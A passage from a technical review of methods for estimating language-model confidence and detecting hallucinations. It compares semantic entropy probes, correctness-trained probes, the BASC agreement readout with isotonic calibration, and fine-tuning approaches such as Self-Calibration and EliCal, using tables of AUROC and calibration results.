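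The results on BioASQ should be interpreted with more caution. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was very high even in the early layers, which Kossen and colleagues attributed to the dataset's many yes-no questions. Answers to a yes-no question have only two likely meanings, so their semantic entropy rarely exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while that of answers to an open question can reach 2.30. A probe can therefore predict the label well by recognising whether a question is yes-no or open, without any information about what the model knows.

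Labels based on correctness allow the same kind of shortcut. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured its size by predicting from the question text alone whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. They trained a classifier on the output of a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts. Across six datasets, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83. On HotpotQA, removing the questions with two possible answers cut it from about 0.7 to 0.55. On many standard datasets, an AUROC of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything specific to the model. Any test of a probe should include a classifier trained on the question text alone as a baseline, which takes little compute.

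### Entropy labels against correctness labels

Kossen and colleagues also trained probes on the same kind of hidden states to predict whether the greedy answer was correct, and compared them with the entropy-trained probes at detecting wrong answers. The results were close when training and test questions came from the same dataset. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.028 in favour of the entropy-trained probes to 0.020 against them. This is a good result for the entropy-trained probes because they were trained without an answer key.

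On unfamiliar datasets the entropy-trained probes were clearly better. Their average lead was 10.5 points for Mistral 7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama 2 7B and 6.2 for Llama 3 70B. For Llama 2 70B it was 7.9 points with short answers and 2.2 with longer ones. Each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the others, although one figure's caption describes training on all datasets except the test set, which would be an easier test. The lead was especially large on BioASQ, so some of it may come from how the two kinds of probe respond to its yes-no questions.

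According to Kossen and colleagues, this made entropy-trained probes the best low-compute detector for unfamiliar questions in 2024. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples still did better, as did two other ten-sample methods.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four newer models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. It used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, held out 150 for testing, and read the hidden state before generation. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the four models. The last column shows the result of combining the two probes' scores in a small logistic regression.

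| Dataset | Sampled entropy | Entropy-trained probe | Correctness-trained probe | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.824 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.732 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.662 |

Sampled entropy beat the entropy-trained probe in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA and BioASQ, the probe for Gemma came within 0.005 AUROC of sampling. On MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions, the probe for Ministral was almost at chance, with an AUROC of 0.539 against 0.772 for sampling. With 150 test questions, a single AUROC typically has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.06, so sampling's consistent lead is more informative than the size of any one gap.

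Phillips and colleagues did not find the same near parity between the two kinds of label. The correctness-trained probe did better in nine of the twelve combinations, with a lead of 11 points for Qwen on TriviaQA. It did worse only on BioASQ, where a probe can predict entropy from the form of the question. However, they did not test the probes on unfamiliar datasets, so their results do not affect the main argument for entropy labels.

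They also found the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues had described. For Qwen on TriviaQA, many correct and incorrect answers shared an entropy of zero, while the correctness-trained probe gave them a range of scores and often rated the incorrect ones riskier. This helps explain why combining the probes works. On TriviaQA, the combination matched ten samples on average, but training it requires an answer key.

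### Why entropy labels might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for their transfer results. One is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so hidden states should represent it more directly than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model and on imperfect grading of answers. In support, they found that when training and test questions come from the same dataset, probes predict the entropy label with a higher AUROC than they predict correctness.

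That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a label may be easy to predict only because the dataset contains a shortcut, as BioASQ does, and a quantity that is easy to read from hidden states may have little to do with errors. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. A measure of how spread out the activations are in one pass separated questions about real entities from questions about invented ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for semantic entropy with five samples. But semantic entropy was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A signal in the hidden states can therefore show very clearly whether a name is familiar and still be worse than semantic entropy at predicting whether the answer is right.

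The other explanation is that correctness-trained probes learn features of the training dataset. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can score well by recognising history questions, but this doesn't help on a dataset that has none. Later work supports this explanation more strongly. Seo and colleagues regrouped the questions in ParaRel, a dataset of factual relations, so that the training and test sets covered different subject areas. The AUROC of their correctness-trained probe on Llama 3 8B fell from 0.888 to 0.703, and the text encoder's fell from 0.826 to 0.576, so much of the original score had come from recognising the subject. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also found large drops between datasets and attributed them to dataset-specific cues.

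If shortcuts are the problem, removing them should improve the transfer of correctness labels. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried this on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They added the word "True" or "False" after each sampled answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate, meaning "True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one. They balanced the four combinations of answer correctness and added word, so the length, style or topic of an answer predicts the label no better than chance. To do well, the probe has to use the model's representation of the added word together with the answer.

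Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks on TriviaQA and tested them on two other datasets. The new labels did better than ordinary correctness labels in five of the six tests, by between 1.6 and 11.1 points, and did worse by 1.2 points in the sixth. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary labels did better for two of the three models. This pattern would be expected if probes trained on ordinary labels learn cues that work only within one dataset. But the two kinds of probe also read different token positions, and the third model improved by almost 12 points on TriviaQA too, so these shortcuts probably don't explain all of the difference. Bhandari and colleagues did not train an entropy probe for comparison, so entropy labels may have an advantage beyond avoiding some of these shortcuts.

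### Probes trained on web-checked facts

Another way to improve correctness labels is to collect more of them, on more varied text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long factual answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check each name, date, citation and similar detail. Each token in a checked detail received that detail's label. They trained a linear probe on about 25,000 answers to score every token as the model writes it. A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens. They also trained a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B.

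| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

In these tests a single pass beats sampling by a wide margin, but the comparison favours the probes in two ways. For long answers, the test labels came from the same checking process as the training labels. In a controlled test, that process found only 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged details. A probe can learn patterns in the checker's labels, including its mistakes, whereas semantic entropy cannot. For TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five samples or in none. This removes the borderline cases and means the scores can't be compared with those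 of Kossen and colleagues.

The advantage on short answers was also much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, the linear probe scored 0.918 and semantic entropy scored 0.910, but the entropy of the next-token distribution, which needs neither sampling nor training, scored 0.938. The gains were clearest on long answers, where one response contains many separate facts and semantic entropy had to be adapted to the task.

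Obeso and colleagues' transfer results bear on the first explanation. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers scored within 5 points of probes trained on TriviaQA itself. On long answers, probes trained on short answers scored about 10 points below those trained on long ones. LoRA probes could also detect errors in text written by other models, usually losing only 2 to 4 points. A signal of the generating model's internal uncertainty should not transfer so easily, because the second model processes only the text. External labels can evidently produce probes that transfer well, given enough varied data. Training on a model's own errors may still help, since *HACK* (2025) found that a probe trained on data not specific to a model was worse at detecting that model's errors.

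Even the LoRA probes found only about 70% of the false details in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production. In a test where the system stopped answering once a token's score was too high, reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. The probes are also designed to detect false details, so they may miss false relationships between real people or events.

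### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write many steps before they answer, so a probe can read the hidden state at many more points. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to predict from the first few tokens of reasoning whether the final answer would be correct. After eight tokens, a baseline that combined next-token entropy with length scored 0.59, and the probe scored more than 21 points higher.

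A predictor that uses the text written so far is a harder baseline to beat. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer, hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.641 for a simple word-frequency classifier on the prompt and the same 48 tokens. The hidden states did not beat every text-based predictor in comparisons across different questions. Some signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question, where question difficulty cannot help.

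Both studies used correctness labels, so they do not show whether a probe on a reasoning model can predict semantic entropy. To train one, developers would have to sample complete chains of reasoning for each label, which takes far more compute than sampling ten short answers. They would also have to choose where to read the hidden state, because the spread of possible final answers can change as the reasoning proceeds.

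## Learning from pairs of answers

A readout can learn from very noisy labels, so developers can skip most of the sampling that labels for a reasoning model would otherwise require. In Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), developed by Zollo and colleagues, a label can be as simple as whether a second answer to the question agrees with the first.

### Why one comparison is enough

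Let Y be the model's first response to a question X, including its reasoning, and let S be the self-consistency of the answer it reaches. Nobody observes S directly. The model then answers X again, independently, and B is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Given X and Y, only the second answer is still random, and it agrees with the first with probability S, so

E[B | X, Y] = S

If the first answer is Canberra and its self-consistency is 0.7, then B is 1 in 70% of cases. A single comparison is a nearly useless estimate of S for that question, because its standard error is 0.46.

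A readout, however, needs only averages over many questions. Let U be any score computed from X and Y, such as the output of a probe on the hidden state. Averaging over all responses with the same score gives

E[B | U] = E[ E[B | X, Y] | U ] = E[S | U]

The first step holds because U depends only on X and Y. It would fail if the score also used the second answer. Suppose three equally common types of response all have a score of 0.5 but have self-consistencies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Their average self-consistency is 0.6, so about 60% of the comparisons will be 1. With enough pairs, a developer can therefore learn to replace a score of 0.5 with a confidence of 0.6, without measuring the self-consistency of any single answer.

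The same reasoning applies to training. For a readout f that predicts from X and Y,

E[(B − f)²] = E[(S − f)²] + E[S(1 − S)]

The last term doesn't depend on f, so the readout that best predicts the yes-or-no labels also best predicts self-consistency. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, has the same property because it is linear in the label.

### A probe and a correction

BASC first fits a logistic regression that predicts agreement from the hidden state at the last token of the first response. If the developer has drawn m second answers to a question and c of them agree with the first, the regression maximises

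Σ [c ln p + (m − c) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability of agreement. Three agreements out of four thus count as three positive examples and one negative, much like the repeated questions that Kadavath and colleagues used to train P(IK).

This regression outputs the score U, which may be badly calibrated because a hidden state has thousands of entries and the training set may have only hundreds of questions. BASC therefore corrects U using isotonic regression on a separate set of questions with one comparison each. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function of U that fits the labels with the smallest squared error.

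The algorithm sorts the questions by score and begins with each question as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher average than the next one, it merges the two and gives the merged block their pooled average. Here it is on eight invented questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score U | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
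| Agreement B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confidence C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

Question 2 has a label of 1 and question 3 a label of 0, so they merge into a block with an average of 0.5. That average is still higher than question 4's label of 0, so question 4 joins the block and lowers the average to 0.33. Questions 6 and 7 also merge into a block with an average of 0.5, and adding question 5 raises it to 0.67. A new question gets the confidence of the nearest score in the table, so a score of 0.45 becomes a confidence of 0.33.

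The confidences of 0 and 1 are unreliable because, with so few questions, each depends on a single comparison. Pooling creates ties but never reverses the order of two scores, so the correction can change AUROC only through those ties.

### The guarantee and its rate

Zollo and colleagues measure the error of the final confidence C against agreement as

CE(B) = E |E[B | C] − C|

which is ECE for an unlimited supply of new questions, without bins. By the same averaging argument as before, E[B | C] = E[S | C], so the calibration error for self-consistency, CE(S), is exactly equal to CE(B). With n questions in the isotonic step, it satisfies

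CE(S) ≤ K n^(−1/6) √ln(n/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where K is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The questions must be independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in use, and none of them may have helped to train the probe. The bound doesn't require the probe to be accurate, or agreement to rise steadily with the score.

Rossellini, Barber and colleagues proved the theorem behind the bound in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026). Each confidence level in isotonic regression is the share of yes labels in a block. Small blocks can produce only a few different fractions, so n yes-or-no labels can never produce more than about 0.88 n^(2/3) levels. Eight labels allow at most four, as in the table above, and a thousand allow about 88. Most levels must therefore pool many questions, which keeps their averages close to the true rates. With k levels,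 the total error is at most of the order of √(k ln n / n), and replacing k with n^(2/3) gives the rate in the bound.

Platt scaling, a common alternative that fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the scores, can't have such a guarantee. It gives almost every new question a confidence that no earlier question had, so there are no repeated observations to check that confidence against.

The guarantee is more useful in theory than in practice. Halving n^(−1/6) takes 64 times as many questions. With the largest possible number of levels, the explicit inequality in the proof by Rossellini and colleagues gives a bound above 1 at 95% probability, even for a million questions. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. They expect the true error to shrink faster. Earlier work assumed that the true curve doesn't fluctuate too much and obtained a rate of n^(−1/3), at which halving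 the error takes only eight times as many questions. For the few hundred questions of a typical experiment, measured calibration is much better evidence than the theorem.

### From agreement to correctness

Users care whether an answer is correct, which BASC never observes. Let Z be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The triangle inequality gives

CE(Z) ≤ CE(S) + E |E[Z − S | C]|

The isotonic step controls only the first term. The second is the average gap between accuracy and self-consistency among answers with the same confidence. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.80 have an average self-consistency of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.60. At this level, the first term contributes 0.02 and the second contributes 0.18, and more pairs can reduce only the first.

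Opposite errors can cancel because the second term averages within each confidence level. If ten answers all have a self-consistency of 0.9 and nine are correct, the gap is zero, even though the wrong answer has the same score as the correct ones. Averaging over larger and more varied groups can only reduce the term. A crude readout may therefore be better calibrated to correctness than the sampled signal it was trained on.

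There is some reason to expect a small gap. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated when confidence is measured over the meanings of sampled answers. But reasoning models have had much more training, which may change how their errors are distributed.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every problem eight times. Two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on, in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the smaller model, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of 500 mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond.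 In a BASC training set, a pair of matching wrong answers is still labeled 1.

The models were also wrong less often with reasoning. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 0.37 to 0.14 on average, so the net effect on agreement as a signal was small. On the 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without it. The inequality's second term therefore has to be measured for each model and task, which requires an answer key.

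### What calibration leaves open

The guarantee doesn't cover ranking or subgroups. If the probe's scores are pure noise, isotonic regression gives nearly every question the average agreement rate, so the outputs can't be used to rank questions. A tutoring system can be calibrated over all its users while being overconfident in Arabic and underconfident in Spanish.

A single comparison per question can't reveal how much the readout is missing. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* with X-rays that a model rates as 50% likely to show a bone that needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly don't. One doctor's opinion per scan can't distinguish these cases, but two independent opinions can, because doctors often disagree in the first case and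 never in the second.

For BASC, the equivalent compares the first answer with two further answers, giving B₁ and B₂. Among questions with the same confidence, the average of B₁B₂ minus the square of the average of B₁ equals the variance of their self-consistency. If this variance is large, the readout is giving the same confidence to questions with very different self-consistency, and better features might separate them. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) earlier used pairs of responses for a related purpose, training a model to estimate the gaps in its own knowledge.

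### Results for nine reasoning models

Zollo and colleagues tested nine models: five from the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), two DeepSeek models and two from Nvidia's Nemotron family. They took 1,000 questions from each of five datasets with free-form answers. GSM8K contains mathematics problems, PolyMath contains mathematics problems in eight languages, and SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions contain factual questions. Three models could not reliably follow the answer format on the factual questions, which left 36 combinations of model and dataset.

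The first answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, the recommended setting for these models, and the comparison answers at 0.7. Mathematics answers counted as agreeing if they matched exactly, and other answers if each entailed the other. The table gives averages over the 36 combinations. For the BASC readout, the probe was trained on five answers per question, and the isotonic step used two.

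| Score | Answers per live question | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASC readout | 1 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Self-consistency | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Readout trained on correctness | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |

The readout was as well calibrated as 100 samples, but its AUROC exceeded chance by only 0.208, which is 62% of the 0.336 that sampling achieved. Using correctness labels instead of agreement labels improved AUROC by just 0.024, so agreement labels can explain only a small part of the gap.

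The comparison with token probabilities overstates the readout's advantage on ECE, because token probabilities are not meant as probabilities of being correct and nobody had recalibrated them. Since the derivation works for any score, a developer could skip the probe and apply the isotonic step directly to token probabilities, which should remove much of their calibration error. The probe itself contributes better ranking, where it leads by 0.053.

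An earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, trained the readout on self-consistency scores from 100 samples per question. It reports results for each dataset, which show where the readout helps.

| Dataset | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, readout | AUROC, 100 samples | ECE, readout | ECE, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
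| GSM8K | 0.655 | 0.694 | 0.798 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| PolyMath | 0.661 | 0.767 | 0.876 | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| TriviaQA | 0.701 | 0.760 | 0.841 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| SciQ | 0.656 | 0.672 | 0.725 | 0.057 | 0.094 |
| WebQuestions | 0.604 | 0.624 | 0.664 | 0.106 | 0.138 |

On SciQ and WebQuestions, the readout ranked answers barely better than token probabilities. These are also the datasets where it was better calibrated than sampling, as expected if a cruder score averages away some of the gap between agreement and accuracy. Across all 36 combinations, the earlier readout's AUROC also averages 0.708. The two versions differ in other ways, but their equal averages suggest that labels from 100 samples rank answers no better than labels from a handful.

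### Readouts without access to activations

Users who receive only a model's text can run the question and response through a second model and use that model's hidden state instead. In the earlier version, Zollo and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 4B and otherwise left the method unchanged. AUROC was similar to that obtained with the answering model's own hidden states (0.689 against 0.694 on GSM8K, 0.781 against 0.767 on PolyMath, 0.757 against 0.760 on TriviaQA, and 0.676 against 0.672 on SciQ), and calibration was nearly identical.

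The readout gets much of its information from the question and evidently doesn't depend on private information inside the answering model. With only the question as input, it had an AUROC of 0.707 on TriviaQA and kept about 80% of the full readout's margin over chance. On GSM8K its AUROC was 0.576 and it kept about 40% of the margin, so the response mattered more there.

Response length is a feature available to any model. Althoubi found that length alone separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on the 500 mathematics problems, for all eight models in the study. Length was much less useful on multiple-choice questions, and its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on other benchmarks. The earlier version used token probabilities and written confidence as baselines, so it is unclear how much the readout adds beyond length. Anyone who trains a readout on reasoning models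 should include length as a baseline.

The test also assumed that the second model could read the complete reasoning. Providers of commercial models may return only a summary or the final answer, which would give the readout less information.

### New languages and datasets

The guarantee assumes that training questions resemble those in use, so Zollo and colleagues also tested readouts on unfamiliar questions. They trained on some languages in PolyMath and tested on others, and transferred readouts between the two mathematics datasets and among the three factual ones. The readouts' average ECE was 0.110, compared with 0.074 for sampling on the same tests, although on familiar questions the readout had been slightly better calibrated than sampling. Sampling doesn't have this weakness because it measures agreement separately for each new question.

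In the earlier version's results for models with at least 4 billion parameters, transfer was hardest across factual datasets. Error was measured with a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. The readout's error was 0.092 across languages, 0.095 across mathematics datasets and 0.134 across factual datasets. Token probabilities had errors of 0.153, 0.113 and 0.283, so the readout's advantage was small in mathematics and large on factual questions.

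Agreement labels need no answer key, so a developer can collect new pairs of answers to users' questions and repeat the isotonic step. This would restore calibration to self-consistency on the new questions, but improving a poor ranking would require retraining the probe.

### Withholding answers and advising another model

A system that answers only when its confidence is high needs a good ranking to choose which answers to withhold, and good calibration to predict how accurate the rest will be. In the earlier version, Zollo and colleagues withheld between 0% and 90% of answers in each of the 36 combinations. At nearly every withholding rate, the readout raised accuracy on the remaining answers more than token probabilities or written confidence did. Its average confidence also stayed close to the accuracy of both the kept and the withheld answers.

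The version that reads only the question can decline it before the model starts to reason. For the DeepSeek models, declining 20% of questions raised accuracy on the rest by about 10% and saved about 20% of the inference compute. This version was usually at least as good as the best competing score that needed a complete response.

Zollo and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini answers from the five Qwen3 models, with confidence estimates attached, and asked it for its own answer and confidence. GPT-4o-mini is stronger on SciQ than any of the five. On average, its calibration error (again the squared variant) fell from 0.27 without help to 0.13 with the readout's estimates, compared with 0.21 with token probabilities and 0.32 with the models' written confidence. The improvement came with some loss of accuracy. When the answers came from the smallest Qwen3 model, GPT-4o-mini's calibration error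 fell from 0.28 to 0.06, but its accuracy fell from 69% to 63%.

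## Fine-tuning the model to report its own agreement rate

Semantic entropy probes and the BASC readout leave the answering model unchanged. Developers can instead fine-tune the model to output its agreement rate across samples, either as the probability of a token or as written text. Users can then get this estimate without access to the model's activations, but the fine-tuning risks changing the model's answers as well.

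### Self-Calibration

The method of Huang and colleagues, called Self-Calibration, trains the probability that the model replies "Yes" when asked whether its finished answer is correct. Its training data are triples of a question, an answer and a confidence, and they require no answer key. Huang and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of nine reasoning datasets and sampled 32 answers per question. For each answer yᵢ they recorded cᵢ, the untrained model's probability of "Yes". The confidence label for an answer y is

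SSC(y) = Σ(yᵢ = y) cᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where the upper sum runs over the samples that match y and the lower one over all samples. They call this soft self-consistency. In the example of Australia's capital, suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.9 for each of the seven Canberra answers, 0.6 for the two Sydney answers and 0.3 for Melbourne. The labels are then 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04, instead of the plain shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model gave every answer the same probability, however inflated, the weights would cancel and leave the plain shares. The weighting therefore uses the differences between answers and ignores uniform overconfidence. Without it, calibration error on unfamiliar questions rose from 0.086 to 0.109 on one dataset and from 0.097 to 0.160 on another.

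The sampling temperature changes from token to token. With the published settings it is 0.8 × 0.8^(1/H), where H is the entropy of the next token, or 0.64 at an entropy of 1 and 0.51 at 0.5. The rule therefore lowers the temperature when entropy is low, although Huang and colleagues describe it as raising it. They sampled test answers at a higher temperature of 1, so the labels probably overstate how often the model agrees with itself in use.

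The loss has two parts:

L = Σ SmoothL1(P(Yes | x, y), SSC(y)) + 0.1 × Σ(SSC(y) > 0.75) [−ln p(y | x)]

The first part moves the probability of "Yes" towards the label. The second trains the model to generate the answers whose label is above 0.75, including their reasoning. This is meant to protect the model's reasoning ability while its confidence changes. Huang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 100,000 examples, drawn equally from each confidence range so that the many high labels would not dominate.

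At test time, the probability of "Yes" after a single answer is the confidence score. The table shows averages over six datasets, three of which were not used in training.

| Model | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.158, 0.072 | 0.746, 0.759 | 70.6%, 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.708, 0.136 | 0.691, 0.793 | 80.6%, 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.282, 0.130 | 0.616, 0.654 | 52.7%, 56.1% |

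ECE fell in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, but AUROC also fell in five of them, including a drop from 0.789 to 0.661 for the DeepSeek model on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. Qwen's starting point also makes its improvement look larger than it is. On GSM8K, the untrained model was right 89% of the time and had an ECE of 0.87, which implies an average confidence of about 2%. Confidence that low is unlikely in such an accurate model. The model probably seldom replied with the exact token "Yes", in which case part of what it learned was the format.

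Huang and colleagues do not report the AUROC of soft self-consistency itself, so we can't tell from their results how much of the sampled signal's ranking ability the fine-tuned model kept.

### Stopping early and weighting votes

Huang and colleagues wanted the confidence mainly to reduce the compute needed for repeated sampling. Their early-stopping rule samples answers one at a time and returns the first whose confidence reaches a threshold. Their weighted vote adds up the confidence of the samples that give each distinct answer, instead of counting those samples as an ordinary majority vote does.

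With sixteen answers per question, weighting votes by confidence raised Llama's accuracy on MathQA from 81.0% to 83.6%. The average gain across three models and three datasets was 0.7 points. Most of that gain did not depend on fine-tuning, since Huang and colleagues still got an average gain of 0.5 points when they weighted the same answers using confidence from the model before fine-tuning. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) also weights votes by a model's assessment of its own reasoning, but without first distilling agreement into the model.

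Calibration contributes little here because a vote compares answers to the same question. Halving every confidence would ruin the ECE but wouldn't change the winner. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers a question twice, once correctly, and assigns a confidence of 1/2 to both answers. These confidences are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help choose between the answers.

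Agreement is an especially weak source of weights. If a readout reproduced self-consistency exactly, an answer with probability p would receive about np of n votes, each with a weight of p, for a total of np². The answer with the largest p also has the largest p², so with many samples the weighted vote and the majority vote have the same winner. Any gain has to come from small samples, where the vote counts are noisy, or from information that agreement doesn't contain, such as the cᵢ in the soft label.

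Early stopping had the same accuracy as the weighted vote in eight of the nine combinations, which makes its results harder to interpret. Two different selection rules should rarely match so closely, so the system may have fallen back on a weighted vote when no answer reached the threshold.

*CaTS*, the version of this work published at the 2026 ICLR conference, reports that early stopping raised accuracy on MathQA from 73.7% to 83.6%. The earlier version gave the same final figure but a baseline of 81.0%, and every method in it chose among answers from the fine-tuned model. If the new baseline uses the original model's answers, the 9.9-point gain reflects better answers as well as better selection among them. *CaTS* also proves that weighted voting beats majority voting. The theorem must assume something about the confidence scores, because weighted voting with equal weights is the same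 as majority voting.

In the most striking efficiency result, weighted voting reached 85.0% accuracy on MathQA with 94.2% fewer samples than majority voting. This saving applies to one accuracy level near the top of majority voting's accuracy curve, where the curve is almost flat and a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a very large difference in samples.

Written confidence can also control when sampling stops. In *Scaling with Confidence* (2026), the model rates each response from 1 to 10, and the system adds up the ratings for each answer and divides by 10. It uses the totals of the two leading answers to calculate the probability that the leader is really ahead, and stops sampling once this probability is high enough. Three matching answers rated 10, with no rival, give a total of 3 and a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.94. If the same answers are rated 5, the total is 1.5 and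 the probability is 1 − 0.5^2.5, or 0.82, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 would continue sampling.

### From agreement to five phrases

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a phrase such as "high confidence" after the answer. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, merged equivalent answers, and calculated each distinct answer's share of the samples. They then used an answer key to fit an isotonic regression that maps this share to the probability that the answer is correct. Finally, they divided the probability range into five equal parts, labelled from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the models on answers with the matching phrase attached.

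The table gives their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test about social situations. The untrained model received a prompt asking for the same kind of phrase.

| Model and dataset | AUROC, fine-tuned phrases | AUROC, 20-sample clustering | AUROC, untrained phrases | Accuracy, untrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.646 | 0.548 | 61.3%, 53.2% |
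| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.601 | 0.545 | 68.5%, 65.3% |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.587 | 63.7%, 60.1% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.603 | 0.539 | 72.1%, 71.2% |

The fine-tuned phrases beat semantic clustering with twenty samples in every comparison, but they were trained to reproduce a different measure, the calibrated share from 100 samples, and Hager and colleagues do not report that measure's AUROC. The fine-tuned models also learned from 20,000 questions with known answers, mostly or entirely of the same type as the test questions, while clustering used none. From these questions, they could have learned which subjects a model tends to get wrong, as Seo and colleagues' correctness-trained probes did.

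Without the isotonic step, the AUROC for Llama on SocialIQA fell from 0.784 to 0.680. A non-decreasing function can't improve the ranking of the labels, so the benefit probably comes from how they are mapped to the five phrases. Raw shares from an overconfident model mostly fall into the top category, and correcting them spreads the same answers over several categories.

The sampling also needs questions that the model has not trained on. If the model has memorised the answers, its samples will agree with each other far more on those questions than on new ones. Hager and colleagues compared two small models, one of which had already seen the questions used to make the labels. For that model, the phrases had a lower AUROC than ordinary token probabilities (0.873 against 0.892), but for the other they had a higher one (0.751 against 0.667).

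### Agreement first, then a thousand answers

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) introduces EliCal, a method that trains on both kinds of label in sequence. The first stage uses about 568,000 factual questions from five datasets. Each question's label is the share of twenty sampled answers that agree with the greedy answer, as judged by a larger model. The second stage continues training on 1,000 questions labelled with the model's success rate on each.

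EliCal reads the confidence before the model answers. It trains only LoRA adapters and a linear output on the hidden state at the last token of the question, using squared error as the loss. A version with the linear output alone, which is an ordinary probe, did worse.

Of the three studies, only Ni and colleagues report AUROC for both a first-stage readout and the agreement score it was trained on. They tested on the five training datasets and five others.

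| Model | Familiar datasets: readout, sampling | Other datasets: readout, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.712, 0.736 | 0.697, 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.714, 0.739 | 0.691, 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.723, 0.746 | 0.729, 0.721 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.720, 0.774 | 0.749, 0.775 |

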